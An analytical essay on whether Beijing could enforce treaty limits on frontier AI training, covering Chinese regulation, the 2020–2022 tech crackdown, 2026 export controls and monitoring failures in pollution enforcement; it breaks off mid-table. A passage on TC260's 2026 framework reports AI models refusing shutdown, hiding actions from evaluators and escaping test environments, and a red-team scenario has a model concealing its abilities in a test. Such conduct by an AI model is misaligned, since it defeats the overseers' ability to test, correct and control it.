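# Enforcing AI limits in authoritarian states, and what it means for international agreements

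## The argument that China would restrain its companies but not its state

The selective enforcement argument against international limits on artificial intelligence is that China could order its AI companies to stop while its government and military carried on in secret, so a treaty would restrain only the other side. The United States and China lead the field, and any limit would achieve little without both. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a dialogue between the two governments that would share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, but neither step would slow development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of those talks, rejected a pause in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American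 Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quoted the remark and disagreed with it.

Bessent gave no mechanism. The selective enforcement argument supplies one, in four premises:

1. Beijing can stop private developers by order. (A private developer is a company that trains AI models and in which the state holds no majority, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.)
2. Beijing would exempt state AI projects, meaning AI development run by or for the government, the military or the security services, whoever employs the staff.
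3. Outsiders could not tell.
4. Democracies, where courts and a free press watch the government, would keep their side.

It follows that a treaty would shift power to China, and would shift more of it the more faithfully the democracies complied.

A Chinese government that meant to cheat could run a secret laboratory whether or not its companies obeyed it, but obedient companies would help hide the cheating. If DeepSeek stopped releasing better models, foreign observers would see a country keeping its word while the military programme continued in secret. If Beijing could not control its companies, China would still be a poor treaty partner, but because it was unable to enforce the limits rather than because it was deceiving anyone. The argument depends more on its other premises. If the state did not exempt itself, there would be no breach, and if outsiders could see a breach, they would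 have a chance to respond. If democracies would cheat too, the treaty might be worthless, but it would no longer favour China in particular.

The treaties in question would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips. The usual measure is compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, counted in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Compute appeals to treaty drafters because they can set a numerical limit on it. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, records some agreement that governments would have to ban models above a certain level of training compute, for example that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Models below that level would have stayed legal.

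Such a ban is a pause, an agreed halt to training more capable models. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause set by treaty, because it argues that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage alone. A pause need not affect the chatbots people already use. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, uses the word more loosely, for a plan in which both countries would slow the training of new models, under monitoring, and keep running the old ones as before. That is close to pacing, an agreed slowing of capability gains without a halt, a term that spread through a July 2026 open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. The difference matters for cheating. Any training run above the agreed limit breaches a pause, whereas pacing requires the parties to first agree on a permitted speed, which a cheat need only exceed somewhat. But a cheat gains more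 under a pause, because its rival has stopped training more capable models.

### Who is who in China

"China" in this argument refers to many bodies with different powers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026 for people preparing the US-China talks, is a useful guide to most of them.

| Body | What it does in AI | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
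| Party leadership: Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee | Sets priorities. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over internet regulation; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology programmes | Gives the order and decides who escapes it |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Party-controlled regulator of online services and public-facing AI; clears generative AI services through a filing and registration system | Enforces the order on companies |
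| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Science and Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards; research funding and innovation policy | Help to enforce limits, but also promote the industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres, investment | Steers the supply of compute |
| People's Liberation Army, under the Central Military Commission | Watches for commercial breakthroughs and connects them to military users | Carries on |
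| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Carries on |
| Private developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, and larger firms such as Alibaba and Tencent | Train most of China's best-known models | Stop |

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both spoken openly about human-level AI and the need for safety testing, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Ministry of State Security has also spoken publicly about AI risks. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter issue, reports that the ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warning the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent, and that the manual's title drew more than a million views on one social network.

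Asia Society points out that no single Chinese body both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority over all the others. The military works through its own channel. The foreign and commerce ministries, which would do much of the negotiating, cannot direct the army or the security services. The military could therefore end up exempt without any plan to deceive, because a diplomat might sign in good faith for institutions he does not control. To Washington, this would look much like fraud, but the remedy would be different. A promise from Xi, who heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, would cover the institutions that a promise from the foreign ministry would not.

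### Dodge and Hochberg's case against a treaty

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of the argument. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing is eager to sign an AI arms control agreement, and they give two reasons.

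On this argument, Beijing intends to cheat. Domestic law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so Chinese leaders know that Americans will obey the rules, "more or less", while the Party makes sure that nobody in China does. Dodge and Hochberg say China does the same in trade, taking the benefits of agreements and using state power to fend off enforcement. China is also behind in AI, especially in foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath most AI products) and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain on balance from a rule that slows everyone else while it tries to speed up.

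They draw their comparisons from history. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to act, even after Hitler became open about his aims. The Soviet Union, they write, had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control treaties, while American institutions made it impossible for the United States to cheat. Those treaties also limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they regulated, and a government that ignored the limits learned more. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

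Dodge and Hochberg consider verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, "almost impossible" against an adversary regime. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They say in a footnote that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the article's middle section, including this passage.) They put the chance that a treaty would really limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They propose instead keeping chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent away from China for as long as the allied lead lasts, and building as fast as possible in the meantime. They cite estimates that the lead will last five to ten years.

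Some of this evidence weakens the conclusion. Outsiders saw the breaches of the Versailles treaty, but the democracies failed to punish them. This supports the claim that a determined government will cheat, but not the claim that nobody could tell. Dodge and Hochberg cite a US State Department compliance report as evidence of Russian violations. The report lists breaches that Washington detected and cannot show how many it missed, so the record leaves open whether outsiders would detect cheating.

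Dodge and Hochberg's remedy is also hard to reconcile with their pessimism about inspection, because export denial works only if somebody knows how many restricted chips exist and where they go. They concede that hardware is the most visible of the inputs, but they also show serious gaps in enforcement. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These gaps are as much of a problem for export denial as for any treaty that counts chips.

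The claim about motive is weaker still. A government that wanted a treaty in order to cheat on it ought to be pressing for one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that favours international limits, collects years of official Chinese statements. They call for governance frameworks, monitoring and human control, but none offers a cap on training. When the head of the American developer Anthropic proposed worldwide pacing in September 2026, an analyst in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) judged China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. Because China is behind, a slowdown that only its rivals observed would be attractive, but one that China also observed might keep it in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any pacing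 deal that did so permanently.

### The same power as a reason to sign

Beijing's hold over its companies can also be used to argue the opposite, that China's political system, whatever else is wrong with it, makes it the better treaty partner. A treaty on frontier AI has to bind people outside government because companies do most of the training, so each government that signs must make its companies comply. A government that can halt an industry by order can do that, but one that must first pass a statute and defend it in court may fail, however sincere it is.

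China's control over its own companies may also give it a reason to seek an agreement with the United States. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control, and so has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model the company cannot control. Beijing can influence that company only through Washington.

This inference establishes only that the state has the capacity to enforce limits. An official who can order DeepSeek to stop can also order a defence laboratory to continue, and the first order doesn't make the second less likely. The selective enforcement argument needs companies to obey the rules, so it fits the view that the rules bind companies but not the Party. It is hard to reconcile with the cruder view, taken literally, that Chinese AI rules mean nothing because Xi and the Party can disregard them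 whenever they like. Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that foreign analysts too often treat the rules as meaningless.

Early forms of both positions appeared in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. China had just published draft rules for generative AI, and some Western readers took them as a sign that Beijing might join a disarmament treaty. Lao Mein (2023) disagreed in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a pseudonymous post written from inside China. Lao Mein argued that the draft dealt with domestic data and training, and that it no more showed interest in a treaty than regulating nuclear power stations shows interest in giving up warheads. The post asked readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe Americans wanted a treaty limiting AI, while the United States was trying to cripple China's AI industry.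 Lao Mein added that China intended to win the AI race.

The replies contain most of the case against this argument. A Westerner who had done business in China recalled paying rent in cash, then seeing the country go nearly cashless almost overnight once its leaders decided on it. Another commenter argued that Beijing might welcome mutual limits even if it did not fear extinction, because if it saw AI as a threat to stability, American AI would be a threat too. Others noted that the draft's training data requirements could keep Chinese companies from building anything like GPT-4, which seemed an odd proposal from a government determined to win. Defenders of the selective enforcement argument also still have to answer one commenter's question about who would ensure that the rules did not stop the supposedly exempt project, if officials gain little by showing initiative.

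In Lao Mein's 2023 post, China refuses to sign a treaty, whereas in Dodge and Hochberg's article it signs eagerly and cheats. Neither outcome is a working treaty, but the same evidence cannot support both, and people who object to a pause often switch between the two arguments. Events have also weakened the most hopeful replies, because China's rules did not hold back its frontier developers. When the final rules took effect in mid-2023, some companies did leave generative AI for industrial uses, but the leading developers went on to produce models that could compete with American ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

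### Three questions in one

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether Beijing can enforce limits on its companies, whether it would apply them to itself, and whether others could know if it did not. Past orders to companies, including the ones that failed, are evidence about enforcement. They provide little evidence about self-restraint, which depends on what the leadership wants and which institutions its rules leave out. Whether others could know depends on what they can learn from chips, electricity use, intelligence services and people who talk, and a government can be all-powerful at home and still be bad at hiding things.

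The last two questions can be combined in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that Beijing, having signed, runs a covert project, meaning AI development that it hides from its treaty partners. Let *d* be the chance that they discover it in time to respond. The chance that the treaty leaves them exposed to a covert state project is then *p* × (1 − *d*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.9, which is close to Dodge and Hochberg's view of Chinese intentions. If *d* is 0.1, the exposure is 0.81. If *d* is 0.8, the exposure falls to 0.18, even with *p* unchanged. In practice, *p* should also fall as *d* rises, because a government that expects discovery has less to gain by cheating. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that a pact doesn't require trust, but does require each side to be confident enough that the other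 is constrained. Treaty partners would also have to be willing to act on what they found, which the powers enforcing Versailles were not.

Exposure alone also doesn't determine how bad the outcome would be. Without a treaty, Chinese state projects go ahead anyway, alongside the private developers. If China cheats on a treaty, the difference is that the other side has slowed or stopped in the meantime. How much the other side loses by doing so depends on how fast a covert project could move once China's own companies had stopped too and the project could no longer borrow from their new models.

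## How Beijing restricts AI companies

People on both sides of the treaty debate tend to accept that Beijing can stop private developers by order, and past cases mostly support them. Chinese authorities have halted a record share sale two days before trading, pulled a ride-hailing app from the country's app stores and undone an American takeover. But these orders dealt with products and deals. There is no known case of Beijing ordering an AI company to train a less capable model, and a treaty on frontier AI would depend on such orders.

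### The written rules

China's AI rules grew out of a dispute over news feeds. In 2017 the Party began a campaign against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms decide what people read. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the official phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to that campaign. At the end of 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other bodies issued a regulation on recommendation algorithms. It created the algorithm registry, a government database that later rules have reused. Developers must register any algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, report which datasets they trained it on and how they use the algorithm, and assess its security themselves. The CAC publishes a shortened version of each filing.

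The next regulation, on synthetic images, audio and text, came out in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC then started on new rules. In April 2023 it published draft measures on generative AI that would have required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a large language model can guarantee. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final measures, published in July, adopted many of these suggestions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed them second, ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures indicates rank in China, so officials could tell that growth now counted for more.

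Article 2 of the final measures matters most for a treaty. It exempts organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and let its own researchers use it without being subject to the measures.

A company must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote the detailed tests. Under its 2024 requirements, developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refused at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. CAC teams audit the results, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the auditors concentrate on politically sensitive subjects. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which suggests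 that companies had learned how to pass.

Later rules follow the same pattern. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new sector-specific ones. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules, since made final, for chatbots that imitate a human companion. They mainly address emotional dependence and harmful content, and the draft called for a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users. China Briefing also describes a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels, assigning each application the strictest level that applies.

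In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that come closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. The guidelines cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that developers must get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. But these duties, too, concern systems in use, and they do not limit how capable the underlying model may be.

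### Pressure without a published rule

Chinese officials can exert considerable influence over a company without citing any AI regulation. They can summon its executives for a talk without going to court, and often without explaining why in public. The Party also has a presence inside private companies, because its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more Party members work. State bodies also take very small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021, a company part-owned by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can learn of a company's plans long before the public does, presumably including plans to train AI models. However, no state-appointed director is known to have vetoed a training run.

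The registration process is partly informal. Officially, a developer files documents, but in practice it waits until the CAC is satisfied and may have to change the model first. This happens in private, so outsiders see the approvals but rarely the refusals.

DeepSeek's treatment after its R1 model made it famous in early 2025 is probably the best evidence of how far informal control can go. The Carnegie Endowment collected reports that the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Officials also told leading AI researchers elsewhere to avoid travelling to the United States.

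This shows that the state can reach individual employees of a private developer within weeks. But the restrictions were meant to protect DeepSeek's work, and staff and owners may accept restrictions that make their company more important more readily than ones that stop its work. The travel limits would also matter to a treaty partner, because researchers who cannot go abroad have fewer chances to tell foreigners what they are building.

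Officials have at least once used informal pressure to restrict the hardware that companies use for training. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The order appeared to favour domestic chipmakers, but it shows that officials can tell companies which computing hardware to buy, even when this puts the companies at a disadvantage.

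### One model, from training to release

No rule required Baidu to get permission before training the first Ernie Bot, but the company needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to release the chatbot to the public. Baidu opened it to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, after the CAC had approved it. For the more than five months in between, Baidu continued to run and improve the model, while the CAC controlled only who could use it.

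A developer that starts a large model today meets the state at these points:

| Stage | What the developer needs | How Beijing can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Securing chips and a data centre | Planning and energy approval for a new site | Refuse the site, or tell companies which chips to avoid |
| Collecting training data | Lawful sources, if the model will serve the public | Object later, when the company files |
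| Training | No licence | Informal order only |
| Use by the company's own staff | No filing under the 2023 measures | Informal order only |
| Launch to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration | Refuse or delay approval |
| Running the service | Labels and content controls | Fine or suspend the service, or have app stores remove it |
| Transfer abroad | Advance registration for listed technologies since October 2026 | Block a sale; refuse a licence, once the draft export rules are final |

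Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the table. The 2023 measures regulate services, and it is unclear whether posting weights for anyone to download counts as providing one. Many of the best-known Chinese models are released worldwide this way, and regulators can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has had the most practice regulating AI at the launch stage, which supports the selective enforcement argument in a way its proponents seldom mention. If Beijing halted releases, DeepSeek, Alibaba and military laboratories could all keep training models without breaking the published rules, so a treaty partner would be foolish to accept a halt in releases as proof that training had stopped.

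### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The strongest evidence for Beijing's power over technology companies is the suspension of Ant Group's share listing in 2020, which had little to do with AI. Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November and raise about $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him and two executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

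In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June that year and raised $4.4 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi on 2 July, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the following month the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion. The government took similar action against whole industries, including a ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects in the summer of 2021 that destroyed most of a sector worth tens of billions of dollars.

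In the Ant and Didi cases, the authorities acted within days and decided the formal penalties later, more than a year later in Didi's case. The speed of those first steps is the main reason to believe an order to AI developers would have an immediate effect.

The fines are only part of the crackdown's cost, and the rest is hard to measure. China's economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. But the country was also going through pandemic lockdowns and a property slump, so these figures are weak evidence of the crackdown's own effect. The weak economy does help explain why the crackdown ended. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the leadership needed growth, and ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind in AI. Regulators softened the generative AI measures, and new rules had to be assessed for their likely economic effects.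 The government put off a comprehensive AI law. Didi's app returned to the stores in January 2023, and in February 2025 Xi received a group of business leaders that included Jack Ma.

The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. The cycle rests on only four periods in about eight years. In the first three, the economy and China's technological confidence rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. They have diverged since DeepSeek's success. Still, the leadership relaxed its strict treatment of the technology companies after about two years, when it became expensive, whereas a treaty's cap on training would have to last through at least one bad economic year, and probably several.

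### The controls of 2026

In 2026 Beijing tightened its controls again, this time on AI in particular. The first big case involved the developer of Manus, an AI agent that attracted wide attention in spring 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 an NDRC office that screens foreign investment for security risks banned the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, 荣 (2026) credits the case with pushing Beijing towards standing controls. A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026.

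In July Reuters reported that the authorities had discussed a more drastic step with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which was to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the talks dated from June and that the commerce ministry led them. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not yet made a decision.

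On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. Exporters could not transfer some of them at all, and would need a licence for the rest. A model's core technology would need one if the model meets any of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
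- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but ranks in the top ten. The draft would have much effect only on ERNIE 5.0. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, which includes models whose developers have published the weights, but Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. This is an odd result for a security measure, because the developer that shared least with foreigners would face the most paperwork.

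Foreign customers could still use even the restricted models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains oversight of sensitive transfers. The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, 谢 and 黄 reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would meet that test. So would publishing restricted technology as open source, though the ministry promises near-automatic licences for doing so.

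In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that officials had also listened to the major companies before publishing the draft. In 2023, the companies had objected after publication. It is unclear whether the October draft settles the question officials raised in the summer, but it is far milder than keeping the best models in China. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance.

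Chinese ministries have proposed an export licence requirement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is the kind of limit that treaty drafters have in mind. The requirement would apply only when technology leaves the country, so a company that trained a model with ten times as much compute and kept it in Hangzhou would not need a licence.

TC260 published the other document of that autumn, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September. The committee's first framework, in 2024, treated loss of control as something future AI might cause. The new one has a box on incidents in which models have already refused to shut down, hidden their actions from evaluators, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control.

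The framework's principles have a much less alarmed tone. TC260 puts innovation first and recommends tolerance toward research and development, with supervised trial zones for new technology. It also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for developing common guidelines on catastrophic risks. None of this is binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the 2025 version as a technical document of the standards committee, and the new version has the same status.

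A government that wanted to limit training would need people who can judge models, and China has started to develop this capacity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous framework recommended an AI safety assessment system, and that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had begun to build a benchmark for evaluating models, covering risks such as data leaks and hallucinations (invented facts). Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not.

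Legislation could still introduce a licence for training. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said in August that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law. The government has worked on such a law, on and off, since before ChatGPT's release.

### What a cap on training would require

If Xi agreed to a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run and ordered it tomorrow, the order would affect perhaps a dozen firms, because few Chinese companies can spare enough chips to reach the cap with a single model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run, so one chip would need nearly three million days to reach the cap. A developer with 10,000 of these chips would need about 290 days, and one with 50,000 would need 58. The CAC already deals with most of the firms that would be affected, and the crackdown suggests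 that their executives would take the order seriously.

The CAC would have more trouble knowing whether companies had obeyed a limit on training. Anyone with a phone could check that Didi's app had been removed, and Meta could hardly have bought Manus in secret, but a training run has no customers and no public launch. The registry doesn't help much, because developers file when they are ready to offer a service, after training is over. The NDRC knows about data centres. The commerce ministry, if its draft becomes final, will have to find out how much compute went into the models that companies want to export. An agency would have to combine this information and collect it before a run, and companies would have reasons to understate their figures. The state could probably solve these administrative problems, since it already audits chatbots for their answers on Taiwan.

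The April 2023 draft is the closest China has come to limiting what its developers could build, and it did so more or less by accident. The regulators backed down within three months, at a time when China knew it was behind. They could have insisted, so the episode is better evidence of how much disadvantage the leadership was willing to accept than of how much power it had. A treaty would reduce that disadvantage by putting American companies under the same limit. In 2023 Chinese companies could object, correctly, that their foreign competitors faced no such rule.

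## Where orders from Beijing are not carried out

Chinese ministries write national rules, but provincial and city officials carry most of them out. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the central government) gives a task to an agent (a mayor, say) who has other interests and knows more about local conditions. The Party can punish a disobedient mayor, since it decides his next job. But it has long given economic growth more weight in that decision than other kinds of performance (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*). A mayor who closed a polluting steelworks obeyed one instruction from Beijing but fell short on growth, which mattered more to his career.

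Beijing often responds to a neglected order with campaign-style enforcement, in which short periods of strictness ordered from above alternate with laxer ones. During a campaign, the neglected order takes priority over others. A treaty limit on training AI models would also have to hold between campaigns.

Local governments have a stake in AI much as they had in steel. According to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), they offer technology companies tax relief, cheap land, subsidised loans, start-up capital and government contracts. China also has 17 national pilot zones for AI, where companies and research institutes may bypass some rules that would slow them down. Anhui province backs iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and Guizhou, a poor inland province, has courted cloud data centres. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to go into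 AI, computing power and electric vehicles, which suggests that the provinces had not been waiting for his instructions.

Under a cap on training, Beijing would depend partly on local officials to report the data centres they had worked to attract. No local government is known to have helped an AI developer break a national rule, but the rules so far have placed little burden on local governments. Bartley argues that the old picture of a fragmented Chinese state fits AI less and less, because the Party now treats strategic technology as a security matter and controls it more directly. The travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff support his argument, but Zhejiang's officials had much more reason to help keep DeepSeek's secrets in the province than they would have to help shut down its training.

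### A treaty proposal tested on China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years and require licences for others above a certain size. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would enforce the plan and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. At a policy hackathon that ControlAI helped to host, one participant red-teamed the plan from China's side, looking for ways it would fail. Three of the weaknesses they found lie below the national leadership.

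The first place this can happen is the regulator. No Chinese regulator is independent of the Party, and ministries, provinces and favoured companies can all put pressure on it. In the participant's scenario, the regulator lets a developer understate one training run, then accepts a test in which a model hid its abilities, and after enough small concessions the developer is far over the limit. The participant cites the halted Ant Group listing as a case of political interference, though that interference made regulation stricter. Because a dependent regulator follows the leadership's priorities, it endangers a treaty mainly when the leadership loses interest in the treaty.

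Local government is the next weak point. A developer that brings a province growth and prestige could count on provincial officials to help shape safety assessments, filter the information that reaches Beijing and delay inspections.

The participant also doubts the companies. *A Narrow Path* borrows from Western drug and nuclear regulation, where firms have internal committees and compliance staff. These are often weak in Chinese technology companies. One example is Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. A developer might pass a paperwork audit while splitting its work so that no single part exceeded the cap. Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched much larger Western models with far less of it, and models can give better answers by using more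 compute after training. American regulators would have just as much trouble relying on training compute.

All of this is conjecture about AI. For air pollution and bitcoin mining, there are measurements.

### What happened to the air readings

China declared a "war on pollution" in 2013. City leaders were evaluated partly on air quality, and their cities' environmental bureaus ran the monitoring stations. Some officials had water sprayed near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. Researchers compared local readings with those from American monitors in five cities. They found that in four of the cities, the local stations systematically reported less pollution than the American monitors when the air was bad.

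Automatic monitors made much of this harder. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared each city's reported level of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after its monitoring became automatic. The reported level rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. The air itself had not changed overnight, so if the automatic readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low.

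City governments adapted to the new monitors. Research summarised in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) used satellites to look for industrial activity. After monitoring was automated, the chance of observing any within three kilometres of a monitor fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas. The air near the monitors also became more humid, which would be consistent with spraying. The researchers found documents from 72 cities setting out special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and limits on coal.

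In 2016 Beijing took nearly 1,500 air-quality monitoring stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. To keep the companies from growing too close to local officials, the central government paid them itself and gave each one cities in several provinces. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities nevertheless became customers of the companies monitoring them. The probability that a city had given its monitoring company some other government contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the company's stations reported cleaner air while satellites recorded no change, and the authorities took fewer actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities where it occurred.

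Fisman and colleagues also looked at the ages of city leaders. Senior officials retire at 60 and must be able to serve three years in a new post, so a leader aged 58 or older when promotions are decided is too old to be promoted. The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and there was no effect among older leaders. This is hard to explain except by ambition, and a mayor who hopes to be promoted for his city's AI industry would be in a similar position.

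Between the end of 2015 and late 2017, Beijing also sent inspection teams to each province for about a month, led by serving or recently retired officials of ministerial rank. The teams took complaints directly from the public and held some 18,000 officials accountable. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied 973 coal power plants in six provinces and found that sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by 25–27% during an inspection, but returned to its old level within two to three months after the inspectors left.

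Other researchers disagree about the details. Feng and colleagues studied 285 cities and found that the general air quality index improved by less than three points, from an average of about 80, and later drifted back. The improvement was only just distinguishable from chance. They did find lasting reductions in PM10 and sulphur dioxide, but *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant effect on sulphur dioxide. City averages can hide what happens next to a power station, which may explain part of the difference. The inspections are much better evidence that Beijing can change behaviour for a month than for years.

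Two of Karplus and Wu's findings suggest problems for a treaty. First, pollution returned soonest at plants that answered to the central government, probably because a city bureau struggles to discipline a company that outranks it. A nationally celebrated AI developer might outrank its local regulator in the same way. Second, the central government could see the pollution return, because its monitors were automatic by then, but did not stop it, so better information would not have been enough unless the government was also willing to keep acting on it.

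China's air did become cleaner over these years, so the orders had some effect. Beijing also kept repairing its measurement system after local officials found a way around it. But each repair took years, and AI models improve a great deal in a year.

### The bitcoin mining ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a ban on a use of compute. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and those who guess correctly earn new bitcoins. In May 2021 the central government promised a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provinces ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, tracks each country's share of the world's mining power:

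| Date | China's reported share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
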